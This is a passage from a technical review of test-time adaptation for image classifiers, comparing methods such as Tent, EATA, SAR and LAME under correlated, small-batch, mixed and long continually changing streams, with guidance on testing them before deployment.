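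The feedback loop in these experiments is tighter than in a car's image classifier, because a language model generates its own future inputs, while the classifier's predictions affect its training signal but not the images its camera records. The 98% figure therefore shouldn't be carried over to image models.

The comparison of distances is harder to dismiss. The model in the closed loop ended closest to its initial weights, with a relative change of 0.0086. The model that learned from the frozen writer moved 0.0139 and degraded little, and one that learned from human text moved 0.0176 and improved. This doesn't contradict Press and colleagues, who measured movement in embeddings, not weights. But an alarm based on weight movement would have gone off first for the model that was improving.

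## Conditions in the data that bring on failure

Errors accumulate when many of them push the shared parameters the same way, and that depends heavily on what is in the stream and in what order it arrives. Some streams also do damage without any feedback, because a badly composed batch spoils the predictions on that batch straight away. An engineer who has recordings from the intended site can check these things before enabling adaptation:

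- how many different classes a typical batch contains
- how many inputs there are in a batch
- whether one batch mixes several conditions, such as different cameras or kinds of weather
- how far the class frequencies differ from those in the training data
- how often an input belongs to none of the model's classes
- how accurate the frozen model is in the worst conditions (this needs some labels)

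### A batch with two classes out of ten

Suppose a network has ten equally common classes, and only two of them, car and truck, have wheels. One channel responds to wheels. In clear weather its average response is 5 for cars and trucks and 0 for the other eight classes, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Over all ten classes, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2.24. Without γ and β, batch normalisation therefore turns a typical car's response into (5 − 1)/2.24 = 1.79, and the later layers have learned to associate 1.79 with wheels.

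Now suppose fog halves every response, so that a typical car gives 2.5. What the later layers receive depends on which images supply the statistics:

| Images supplying the statistics | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised value for a foggy car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored clear-weather training data | 1.00 | 2.24 | 0.67 |
| Fog, all ten classes equally | 0.50 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| Fog, only cars and trucks | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
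| Fog, 80% cars and trucks | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.45 |
| Half fog, half clear, all ten classes | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.98 |

Adapting to a foggy batch with balanced classes restores the correct value exactly. Adapting to a batch of only cars and trucks removes the wheel signal, because the batch statistics reflect those two classes rather than the fog. This is worse than leaving the model frozen, which gives 0.67.

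### Runs of similar labels

In video and sensor data, samples of the same class tend to arrive together. A car's camera on a motorway records mostly other cars, and a person who is asleep stays asleep for hours. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, measured the effect by feeding a network the same CIFAR-10-C images in shuffled order and in class-correlated order, 64 at a time. The frozen model had 42.3% error in both cases. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics lowered the error to 21.6% on the shuffled stream but raised it to 73.4% on the correlated one. Tent's error rates were 18.8% and 76.4% respectively.

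Re-estimating the statistics therefore caused most of the harm, and entropy minimisation added only three points. On CIFAR-100-C, re-estimation on a correlated stream still gave slightly lower error than the frozen model (65.0% against 66.6%), but much higher error than re-estimation on a shuffled stream (46.6%).

The effect also appeared when video frames were kept in their natural order. On KITTI driving video with added rain, error was 12.3% with the frozen model, 35.4% with re-estimated statistics and 39.6% with Tent. Larger batches helped most methods in the CIFAR-10-C tests because each batch then spanned more runs, but they also delay the system's predictions.

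Gong and colleagues' method, NOTE, has two parts. Its normalisation layers keep the stored statistics unless a single image's statistics deviate by more than sampling error would explain, and then correct only for the excess. NOTE also keeps a small memory of images, collected evenly across time and predicted classes, and updates the model from this memory instead of the latest batch. It had 21.1% error on the correlated stream and 20.1% on the shuffled one. The new layers alone had 24.6% error on both, so they account for most of the gain, but the network has to be trained with them. The memory can be added to an ordinary batch-normalised network, which then had 27.5% error on the correlated stream.

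A run of one class also biases the entropy updates, even when the statistics are sound. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) explain in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* that each update moves the decision boundary further from the images in the current batch. If several batches contain only trucks, the boundary can move past the cars, and the model then misclassifies the next car as a truck. In their test on class-ordered batches, the model collapsed at two of three learning rates, and the entropy curves showed no usable warning sign.

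Their alternative, LAME, leaves the network frozen and corrects only its output probabilities, one batch at a time. It starts from the model's probabilities q and repeatedly recomputes the corrected probability z of class k for image i:

zᵢₖ ∝ qᵢₖ exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼₖ)

Here wᵢⱼ measures how similar the features of images i and j are. If an image has 60% on "car" and 40% on "truck", and its only neighbour has w = 1 and 90% on "truck", one step changes the image to 40% on "car" and 60% on "truck". This helps when neighbouring images share a class, which is common in a correlated stream. Boudiaf and colleagues report an average gain of 6.7 points over the frozen model on correlated streams and a loss of about half a point in the worst shuffled cases. Gong and colleagues found the same pattern, with LAME lowering error from 42.3% to 36.2% on the correlated stream and raising it to 44.1% on the shuffled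 one.

Later work supports both findings. In the correlated-stream tests of *Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams* (2024), more than half of the earlier methods did worse than the frozen model, and LAME beat it only when the correlation was strong. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) still lists redundant batches and class imbalance among the conditions that can disrupt online adaptation.

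### Small batches and the type of normalisation

With a batch of one, batch normalisation takes its statistics from a single image. Every image then has the same average response in each channel, so the network can no longer use that average to tell an image full of wheels from one without any.

Group normalisation, like layer normalisation, treats each image separately, but it computes a mean and variance for each group of channels. With either type, the output for an image doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, tested whether this makes adaptation safer. They ran Tent on ImageNet-C at the highest severity under three difficult conditions. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

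| Network | Frozen | Images in class order | One image per batch | 15 corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 13.4 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 29.9 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 16.5 |

The batch-normalised network failed in all three conditions. In a separate test, its accuracy dropped sharply once batches had fewer than eight images. Group normalisation reduced the damage but still left Tent below the frozen model. The transformer gained a lot in two of the three conditions, but it differs from the ResNets in much more than its normalisation, so we can't tell from the bottom row how much layer normalisation contributed.

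Changing the normalisation doesn't remove the entropy loss or its trivial solution. On heavy Gaussian noise, the group-normalised network ended up giving every image the same class, even with balanced classes, where the batch-normalised network adapted well. Niu and colleagues' proposed method, SAR, filters samples and looks for flat regions of the loss. It raised the group-normalised network's accuracy to 37.2% on class-ordered images. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, again finds group and layer normalisation more stable and again reports collapse with both.

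*The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that uses single-image batches throughout. Label order made almost no difference to Tent on the vision transformer. Over all 15 corruptions without a reset, Tent's accuracy averaged 47.9% on shuffled images and 48.9% on class blocks. But the accuracy of EATA, a variant of Tent that skips uncertain and redundant images, fell from 59.9% to 9.1%. Layer normalisation therefore doesn't make every method safe on correlated labels.

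Hwang and colleagues also ran the group-normalised ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C fog 100 times, reshuffling the images each time. Three recent entropy-based methods, DeYO, SaTeen and ReCAP, fell below 5% accuracy in 66, 62 and 33 of the runs, respectively. ReCAP still averaged 39.2% over all 100 runs, above the 33.6% that Niu and colleagues report for the frozen network on fog. A good average, or a single good run, can therefore come from a method that fails a third of the time. Hwang and colleagues' own method, which pulls features towards fixed targets and resets the model when its predictions concentrate on a few classes, never failed in this test.

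Small batches also make other batch-level estimates noisy. Kang and Guo's method for vision-language models, which classify images by comparing them with text, includes a correction that shrinks such estimates. On CIFAR-10-C, they found that the correction added 0.5 points of accuracy with batches of 16 and 7.0 points with batches of four. Not every method has this weakness. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, the method in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) lost only 0.06 points when the batch size fell from 64 to one, but its total gain over the frozen model was also small, at 1.7 points.

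### Several shifts in one batch

A server that receives images from many cameras may put fog, glare and sensor noise in the same batch. Batch normalisation then computes one mean and one standard deviation for all of them. In the worked example, statistics from a half-foggy batch give 0.98 for a foggy car and 2.38 for a clear one, when both should be 1.79. Compared with the stored statistics, the batch statistics bring the foggy car's value closer to 1.79 and move the clear car's value further from it.

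The mixed column in the SAR results shows the largest drop for group and layer normalisation, but mixing may not be the only cause. The mixed stream had 750,000 images, 15 times as many as a single corruption, so the model also had far more time to drift. At severity 3, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy on the same mixture from 53.8% to 70.2%, but lowered the group-normalised network's accuracy from 54.0% to 33.1%. Mixing evidently does not have to cause failure if the individual shifts are moderate and the network suits the method.

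One practical remedy is to sort inputs by camera or site before forming batches, where that information is available. Methods that correct each batch using its current features may also work better. *MixTTA* (2026) reports gains under mixed shifts for one such method, but only a marginal gain for another that aligns features to a fixed target.

### Changed class frequencies

Class frequencies can also change permanently, for example when a camera moves from a city street to a lorry depot. Adaptation then suffers even if the stream is perfectly shuffled. In the worked example, a stream that is 80% cars and trucks gives a foggy car 0.45, again worse than the frozen model. Larger batches don't help because they only estimate the 80% mix more precisely.

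Boudiaf and colleagues simulated a change in class frequencies by making a few classes very common and most rare. The methods that adapt the network then failed to improve on the frozen model, but LAME improved on it.

Forcing the model to predict all classes about equally often can prevent class collapse, but it relies on the classes being balanced in the data. At the depot gate described earlier, balanced predictions over three or more classes would be wrong most of the time.

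### Inputs from unknown classes

A deployed classifier will receive inputs that belong to none of its classes. If a car–truck classifier sees a deer and assigns 60% to "car", the entropy step worked through earlier raises this to 65%, just as it would for a real car. The update can't be correct, because a deer is neither a car nor a truck. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes the result as overconfident predictions on unknown inputs and a worse decision boundary for the known classes.

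Adaptation can also weaken the common safeguard of flagging an input as unknown when its entropy is high. This safeguard works only if unknown inputs have clearly higher entropy than known ones. *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025) found that a larger entropy gap was associated with better results, and that Tent fails to widen the gap because it lowers the entropy of both groups. Several newer methods minimise entropy on inputs that look known and maximise it on those that look unknown. They depend on telling the two groups apart, but a known object in thick fog can easily look unknown.

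### Severe shifts and very mild ones

A severe shift makes most pseudo-labels wrong, and adaptation then often fails, but not always. In Niu and colleagues' single-image tests, the frozen vision transformer was right on 9.5% of images with Gaussian noise, 8.2% with impulse noise and 6.7% with shot noise. Tent raised accuracy to 42.2% on Gaussian noise and 43.3% on impulse noise, but lowered it to 1.0% on shot noise. Frost started much higher, at 26.5%, and still fell to 16.9%, so starting accuracy was a poor predictor of the outcome. A site with such conditions needs a trial on its own labelled images, repeated over many image orders.

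A model that is already doing well has little to gain from adaptation. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested a batch-normalised network on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, testing each shift separately in batches of 200. Tent raised average accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4% at the highest severity, but only from 86.9% to 90.9% at the lowest. Each of the three methods they tried was less accurate than the frozen model in six or seven of the 75 cases. These were mostly slight changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the frozen model was already at least 90% accurate. A vehicle driven mostly in good weather would mostly encounter cases like these.

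### Sensitivity to the learning rate

The learning rate affects how much harm any of these conditions can do, and choosing it properly requires labels. Boudiaf and colleagues tuned Tent's settings for each of 12 scenarios in turn and applied them to the other 11. Poorly matched settings could leave the adapted model up to 66 points below the frozen one, with the worst results on correlated and imbalanced streams.

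They also used one ResNet-50 to choose a single compromise setting, then tried that setting on another release of the same architecture. On the original network, Tent averaged 49.7% over seven test scenarios, against 52.1% for the frozen model. On the other release, Tent averaged 28.5%, against 53.4% for the frozen model. Even a routine replacement of the source model can therefore invalidate the earlier tuning.

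*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), which introduced the TTAB benchmark, compares ten methods under the same conditions. It finds that they are exceptionally difficult to tune, because each update depends on the batches before it, and that none of them handles every common type of shift, even with the best settings.

Newer models can still be sensitive to the learning rate. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) tested CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard to classify. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered one prompt-tuning method's accuracy from 52.7% to 47.4%. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) also reports high sensitivity to the learning rate in medical image segmentation. It notes that entropy and similar substitutes for labels vary too much between hospitals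 to be a reliable guide for tuning the learning rate.

*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing settings without a fully labelled test set. Many worked reasonably well in most cases, but the only consistently good ones used some supervision, either a few labelled test samples or the original training data. A team with neither has no dependable way to set the learning rate.

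### Malicious inputs

Inputs in a batch may share normalisation statistics, and they all contribute to the same parameter updates, so one user's inputs can change the answers another user gets. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small fraction of malicious samples in a batch can make a model misclassify other people's unaltered inputs. The attack was highly effective against six TTA methods on several benchmarks. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) measures the harm as the error rate on benign users' inputs, which is also the right measure for a security review.

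Normalising each image separately stops malicious inputs from affecting other predictions through shared statistics, but they can still do so through the updates to γ and β. Limiting how much of a batch can come from one user should reduce both risks. Wu and colleagues examined two countermeasures and concluded that operators have to give up some of the benefit of adaptation to gain security. A frozen model that uses its stored statistics doesn't have this weakness, because one user's input can't affect another user's prediction.

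## Testing an adaptive model on long and changing streams

A recording from the intended site can show whether images arrive ordered by class or in very small batches before adaptation is switched on. Damage that builds up over many updates appears only in long runs, so the test has to be long too. The test also needs labels for scoring, which the adaptation algorithm never receives.

### A test in seven steps

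1. Fix the frozen baseline. Run the source model, with its stored normalisation statistics, on exactly the inputs that the adaptive model will receive. A second baseline that re-estimates the statistics but makes no gradient updates shows how much the updates add.
2. Set the stream length from the intended service life. A camera that records 15 frames a second for an hour a day produces about 197 million images in ten years. If the system goes back to its source weights whenever the car starts, a stream as long as the longest plausible drive is enough.
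3. Vary the order of the conditions and the speed at which they change. In the experiments of *SHIFT* (2022), which introduced a simulated driving dataset, Tent needed a lower learning rate for slow shifts and a higher one for fast shifts. A setting that suits dusk may not suit a tunnel.
4. Return to earlier conditions, including the original ones. In the same experiments, the learning rate that adapted best to the new conditions caused the largest loss of accuracy on the original ones.
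5. Repeat the whole stream with different random seeds and count the runs that collapse.
6. Choose the learning rate and other settings without labels from the test stream.
7. Report the worst stretch and the worst class as well as the mean. For medical images, *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) also recommends measuring calibration (whether 80% confidence means being right 80% of the time) and whether the model's explanations stay stable.

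The stream should also arrive at its real speed. Most tests hold back the next batch until the algorithm finishes its update, but a real camera keeps producing images. Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, kept the stream running during updates. When a batch arrived during an update, methods that carry their updates forward, such as Tent, labelled it with the most recently updated version of the model. Tent could therefore adapt to only a third of the batches, and its error on ImageNet-C rose from 57.3% to 61.6%. SAR, which is slower, had a lower error than Tent in the usual test but a higher one here, rising from 56.2% to 63.4%.

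### Continually Changing Corruptions

Before 2023, the usual long test joined the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, at the highest severity, into one stream of 750,000 images. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) found this stream too short to expose some failures. The stream's difficulty also jumps from one corruption to the next, so if accuracy falls when fog begins, the cause may be the fog or the earlier updates.

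Their replacement, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), keeps the difficulty for a frozen model nearly constant. Each image receives two corruptions, one after the other, each with a severity from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. Press and colleagues first measured a frozen ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 images for each combination of corruptions and severities, which took more than 463 million corrupted images. A program then finds a gradual path from one corruption to the next. Each step lowers the old corruption's severity or raises the new one's by 0.25, and the program picks the path whose average frozen accuracy is closest to a target.

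The targets are about 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. Each step has 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, which gives three speeds of change. Each speed is run with three random orders of corruptions, so there are nine runs per difficulty level and 27 in all, each with 7.5 million images. A transition on CCC-Medium takes 34 steps on average, so a run at the middle speed contains about 110 transitions.

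These are the 2023 results for a ResNet-50, in per cent accuracy averaged over whole runs. ETA is EATA without the penalty that keeps the model's weights near their source values.

| Method | 750,000-image stream | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
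| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |

On the shorter stream, ETA looked stable and scored higher than EATA, but on CCC-Medium it collapsed almost completely. CoTTA's accuracy was declining on the shorter stream, which was too short to show where the decline would stop. EATA was the only one of the seven published gradient-based methods that stayed above the frozen model at all three levels. With a vision transformer, however, EATA beat the frozen model on the shorter stream (44.4% against 40.1%) but lost to it on CCC-Medium (38.5% against 42.0%). Press and colleagues also tested periodically resetting the model, which a later section covers.

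CCC also has gaps. It draws images at random, so it doesn't test runs of similar labels. It also leaves out the mild shifts on which a frozen model does well and adaptation can help little. CCC-Hard is mainly a stress test, since few people would deploy a classifier with 2% accuracy.

### Returning to the same conditions

A surveillance camera records roughly the same changes of light every day. Hoang and colleagues designed their recurring test to imitate this repetition. The model goes through a fixed series of conditions 20 times without a reset. Comparing the error on the first pass with the error on later passes cancels out differences in difficulty between conditions. The stream also groups images by class, which CCC does not. The methods they checked showed the same pattern of failure when the order of the corruptions was shuffled on each pass.

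The test separates immediate harm from accumulated harm. On CIFAR-10-C, where the frozen model had 43.5% error, CoTTA already had 82.2% on the first visit, which suggests that the class-ordered batches caused the harm. On ImageNet-C, EATA started with 60.4% error against 82.0% for the frozen model, improved slightly on the second visit and exceeded the frozen model's error on the sixth. A single-visit test would have recorded a gain of more than 20 points. EATA had not collapsed over 7.5 million images of CCC with a ResNet-50, so the grouping by class is a likely reason for its failure here, although other details of the two tests differ.

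TRIBE, another self-training method, shows why mean error is not enough. Its error on ImageNet-C rose from 63.6% on the first visit to 79.8% on the tenth, 85.0% on the eleventh and 99.4% on the thirteenth. It was wrong on more than 99% of images on each visit from the thirteenth to the seventeenth, yet its mean error over all 17 visits works out at 81.6%, slightly better than the frozen model's.

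### Choosing settings without test labels

Many published results use the learning rate that scored best on the test labels, which an operator will not have. Cygert and colleagues compared several substitutes, using batches of ten images. For the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C in sequence, the chosen settings led to these accuracies in per cent:

| Basis for choosing the settings | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|
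| None (frozen model) | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Lowest prediction entropy | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Most consistent predictions on altered copies of an image | 29.8 | 23.4 |
| Accuracy on source data after adaptation | 28.0 | 28.9 |
| Accuracy on a different corrupted dataset | 31.1 | 14.6 |
| Accuracy on 100 labelled test images | 30.3 | 32.3 |
| Accuracy on all test labels | 31.4 | 36.0 |

Choosing settings by entropy fails badly because it favours models that give the same answer for every input, which entropy minimisation already tends to produce. Accuracy on source data is a safer criterion, but it requires some of the original training data. In the plots for EATA, it was the only label-free measure that clearly separated usable settings from collapsed ones, though it usually missed the best setting.

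A hundred labels usually brought the result within a point of the best available setting. An accuracy of 30% measured on 100 images has a standard error of nearly five points, but the labels were still enough because the candidate settings were compared on the same images and the main task is to avoid the very bad settings. An engineer could label 100 images from a trial recording and keep them out of the final test.

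Settings that work on a short stream can fail on a longer one. Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C stream ten times. With settings chosen on a different dataset, Tent scored 59.6% on a single pass but 28.7% on the repeated stream, where the best available setting scored 60.4%. The recording used for tuning should therefore also be long.

EATA's results on CCC have a related weakness, because they benefited from a penalty weight chosen with test labels. On four corruptions reserved for tuning, a weight of 100 gave higher accuracy than the original weight of 2,000 (47.1% versus 44.0%). On CCC-Hard, the smaller weight did worse (3.8% versus 8.7%). Press and colleagues kept 2,000 because it did better on CCC overall.

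### A stable run of 256 batches

An August 2026 study by Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse in a continuous run on CIFAR-10-C. The stream had 256 batches in blocks of 32 and covered six corruptions at the highest severity, two of which appeared twice. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% the first time to 76.4% the second, and its accuracy on motion blur stayed near 86.6%.

A run of 256 batches is a very short deployment. Guha Majumdar and Saha do not give the batch size for this run, but at the 200 images per batch used in their main experiments, it would contain 51,200 images. That is 0.7% of a single CCC run, or just under an hour of images from the car camera in step 2, and about 0.03% of that camera's ten-year stream.

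Tent might well have stayed stable for much longer on these data. Press and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10-C for 100 million images without a collapse, although it collapsed on every difficulty level of CCC, which uses ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Whether Tent collapses therefore depends on the dataset as well as the length of the stream. Hoang and colleagues did find collapse on CIFAR-10-C, but their images were grouped by class.

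In the study's separate tests of each corruption and severity, Tent raised accuracy on the hardest condition, heavy impulse noise, from 27.1% to 67.0%. Averaged over severities, it gained 28 points on noise and 15 on blur, but only 5 on weather. Its losses under mild changes were small, such as 1.1 points with the mildest change of brightness. Small losses still matter if they are frequent. Tent's average gain at the highest severity was 25 points, so a system that gains that much under heavy corruption but loses 1.1 points in ordinary light improves overall only if heavy corruption makes up more than about 4% of its inputs.

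EATA was almost inactive, with accuracy that differed from that of re-estimated statistics by an average of 0.09 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to the filter that discards uncertain images, but the filter for redundant images is a more likely cause. It discards any image whose predicted probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 with a running average of earlier predictions. If ten classes are equally common, that average is close to 0.1 for each class, and its similarity to a fully confident prediction is 1/√10, or about 0.32. The filter would then reject nearly every image after the first updates. With 1,000 classes, the similarity is 1/√1000, or about 0.03, so the filter would keep the image.

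EATA made hardly any updates over the 256 batches, so its stability is not evidence that its updates are safe. A test report should state how many inputs contributed to updates.

### Streams from the real world

Sójka, Twardowski and colleagues (2023), in *AR-TTA*, compared corruption benchmarks with two driving streams. CLAD-C has 17,092 images from real roads in chronological order, by day and night. SHIFT-C has 380,667 images from a driving simulator, covering 14 combinations of weather and time of day. All methods worked on batches of ten. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

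| Method | ImageNet-C | CLAD-C | SHIFT-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.1 | 81.3 | 93.5 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 26.9 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Tent | 29.2 | 71.5 | 82.7 |
| CoTTA | 15.5 | 72.6 | 77.4 |
| SAR | 30.8 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| EATA | 31.5 | 71.1 | 85.1 |

Four of the five adaptive methods improved accuracy on ImageNet-C, but all five reduced it on both driving streams. The ranking also changed, with CoTTA the worst of the five on ImageNet-C and the best on CLAD-C. Average accuracy again understates some of the losses. On the last part of SHIFT-C, foggy nights, CoTTA had 66.2% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for the frozen model. When Sójka and colleagues gave every class equal weight, CoTTA's accuracy over the whole stream fell to 47.2%, compared with 89.5% for the frozen model.

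Most of the loss on CLAD-C came from the normalisation statistics. A teacher–student method that took its statistics from each batch of ten scored 71.1%. Blending them with the stored statistics, with more weight on the batch when the shift was larger, raised the score to 83.8%, above the frozen model. So adaptation does not always fail on natural shifts. In *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (2022), all the adaptive methods tested also beat the frozen model on ImageNet-R and on DomainNet-126, which contains photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. But Tent, SAR and EATA stayed below the frozen model, even with the best settings, when Cygert and colleagues ran DomainNet-126 in batches of ten.

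Driving studies on other tasks also have mixed results. *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025) reports that Tent was often worse than the source model at labelling pixels in SHIFT's gradually changing scenes. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports gains for models that plan a car's path. While image contrast worsened and then recovered, adaptation reduced path-planning error by 9.6% and the collision rate by 15.5%, averaged over five models. However, the corruption was synthetic and the change lasted only 20 frames.

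Results from wearable sensors vary between people, so testing a method on one person can be misleading. When Gong and colleagues re-estimated the statistics on HARTH, a set of recordings of everyday activities, average error rose from 62.6% to 68.6%. Error fell for three of the seven wearers, in one case from 86.2% to 70.3%, and rose for the other four, in one case from 44.7% to 73.8%.

Synthetic and real shifts favoured different methods in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Wu and colleagues report that gradient updates to the normalisation scales and shifts reduced forecasting errors when they added gradual drift to electricity data. They then predicted the daily direction of two US share funds and the euro–dollar exchange rate from 2020 to 2025. On both funds, gradient updates gave significantly worse forecast losses than the frozen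 model, and re-estimated statistics gave significantly better ones. They also claim a significant gain from re-estimation on the exchange rate, but the sign of their test statistic implies a loss under their own convention. All the models predicted the direction correctly only about half the time, so the practical differences were small.

*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* compared 20 methods on seven kinds of medical scan and photograph, with real differences between hospitals and devices as the shifts. No type of method was consistently best, and several methods got much worse under large shifts. Some of the test sets are too small (60 patients for brain MRI, 20 for liver CT) to show slow damage over months of use.

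Synthetic corruptions are thus more useful for rejecting a method than for approving one. Tent and CoTTA collapsed on CCC and also lost accuracy on both driving streams. EATA passed CCC with a ResNet-50 but still lost about ten points on real driving data. Sójka and colleagues conclude that corruption benchmarks do not reliably estimate practical performance, and the evidence from sensors and markets supports this. The final test should use labelled recordings from the intended site, in their original order.

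### What a test without collapse can establish

One collapse is enough to prove that a method can fail with those settings on that stream, but a run without a collapse shows only that the method was stable on that stream for that long. On CIFAR-10-C, TRIBE's error rose only from 15.3% to 18.0% over 20 visits, but the risk of collapse became clear when Hoang and colleagues extended the test to 40. Extrapolating from the flat part of an error curve is unsafe because the error can start to rise faster.

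A small change in the data can also determine whether accuracy collapses. Press and colleagues ran Tent on an artificial problem with two classes and two input dimensions. In one version, accuracy rose and stayed high. When they increased the noise in one direction and kept the model and learning rate the same, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. A model that remains stable in a test with light rain may therefore still fail in heavy rain.

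Repeated runs put only a loose upper limit on the probability of collapse. If none of 30 independent runs collapses, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. Both figures assume that the runs resemble deployment and last as long. Thirty reshuffled copies of one week's recording are not independent runs, because they all contain the same weather, places and objects.

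An operator can avoid some of the extrapolation by resetting the model to its source weights once it has adapted for as long as the test lasted. The test then covers the length of each adaptation period, but it still doesn't cover conditions that were absent from the recordings.

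## Filtering samples and reshaping the loss

ETA, which looked stable on the 750,000-image stream and then collapsed on CCC-Medium, is Tent with a filter in front of it. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, designed it to skip images that might mislead the model and to save the time spent computing their gradients. (EATA adds a penalty on parameter change, which the next section covers.)

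### ETA's two filters

Niu and colleagues first sorted noisy ImageNet-C images by entropy and ran Tent on different portions of them. The confident images helped most, and including the most uncertain ones made the model worse. ETA therefore skips every image whose entropy E(x) is not below a threshold

E₀ = 0.4 ln C

where C is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes, E₀ = 2.76, which is the entropy of an even split between about 16 classes. An image that passes gets the weight

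S(x) = exp(E₀ − E(x))

and the loss is S(x) times E(x). An implementation should treat the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the product falls as E rises above 1, and the update would make the model less sure of those images.

Suppose the model assigns an image of a truck 80% probability of being a car and 20% of being a truck. The entropy is 0.5, so the image passes the filter with a weight of exp(2.26), or about 9.6. An image with an entropy of 2.5 gets a weight of only 1.3. The confident mistake therefore counts about seven times as much as the uncertain prediction, whether or not the uncertain one is right. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), entropy minimisation assumes that confident predictions are usually correct. ETA's weighting relies on this assumption more heavily than Tent does.

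The second filter is the redundancy test, which skips an image if its prediction is too similar to m, a running average of the predictions ETA has trained on. Each new batch contributes 10% of the updated average. With a threshold of 0.05, this test probably left EATA almost inactive on CIFAR-10-C. Niu and colleagues used 0.05 only for ImageNet and 0.4 for CIFAR-10.

This filter also slows class collapse, but doesn't stop it. If the other 999 classes are evenly represented in m, the filter rejects a fully confident "geyser" prediction once "geyser" makes up more than about 0.16% of the average, compared with a balanced share of 0.1%. But only images that pass the filter enter the average, so the share of "geyser" falls as other classes come in, and the filter then accepts "geyser" predictions again. On a motorway, it would limit "car" predictions in the same way, even if they were all correct.

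On heavy Gaussian noise, Tent had 71.6% error with a ResNet-50. The entropy filter and weighting lowered this to 65.7%, and adding the redundancy filter lowered it to 65.0%. The number of images used for updates fell from 50,000 to 26,694 and then to 19,121. However, Niu and colleagues picked the factor of 0.4 after a sweep on this same corruption, where values from 0.4 to 0.5 worked best, so test labels influenced the choice. When Press and colleagues later tried 0.7 on CCC, even EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance at every difficulty level.

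### SAR: large gradients and flat regions

Niu and colleagues based SAR on how gradients behave when Tent collapses. They ran Tent on a group-normalised ResNet-50 and found that, under heavy noise, the size of the gradient jumped as the model started to give every image the same class, then dropped to almost zero. With milder noise, it stayed in a steady range and the model adapted well.

The entropy formula partly explains why uncertain images can produce large gradients. For the 80–20 image above, the gradient on the leading logit is −0.22. If an image instead has 50% on "car" and the other half spread evenly over 999 classes, its entropy is 4.15 and the gradient is −1.73, nearly eight times as large. This larger gradient pushes the prediction towards "car" only because "car" already leads. The gradient doesn't always grow with uncertainty, though, since it falls back to zero when all the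 classes are equally likely.

Filtering by gradient size directly would need a different threshold for each model and kind of shift. Entropy always lies between 0 and ln C, so SAR uses that. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. Discard images with an entropy above 0.4 ln C.
2. Compute the gradient g on the rest and take a trial step uphill, ε = ρ g/‖g‖, with ρ = 0.05.
3. Discard any images that are still too uncertain and compute the gradient at θ + ε.
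4. Go back to θ and use that gradient for the real update, θ ← θ − η ∇E(θ + ε).

The trial step is needed because some confident images also have large gradients and pass the filter. Using the gradient from the worst nearby point steers the model towards flat regions, where the loss changes little when the parameters move, so an occasional large update should do less damage. But a model that confidently predicts "geyser" for every image is also in a flat region, so the method makes collapse less likely without making it a worse solution to the objective.

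Niu and colleagues added the parts one at a time on class-ordered ImageNet-C images, with these average accuracies in per cent:

| Method | ResNet-50, group normalisation | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 30.6 | 29.9 |
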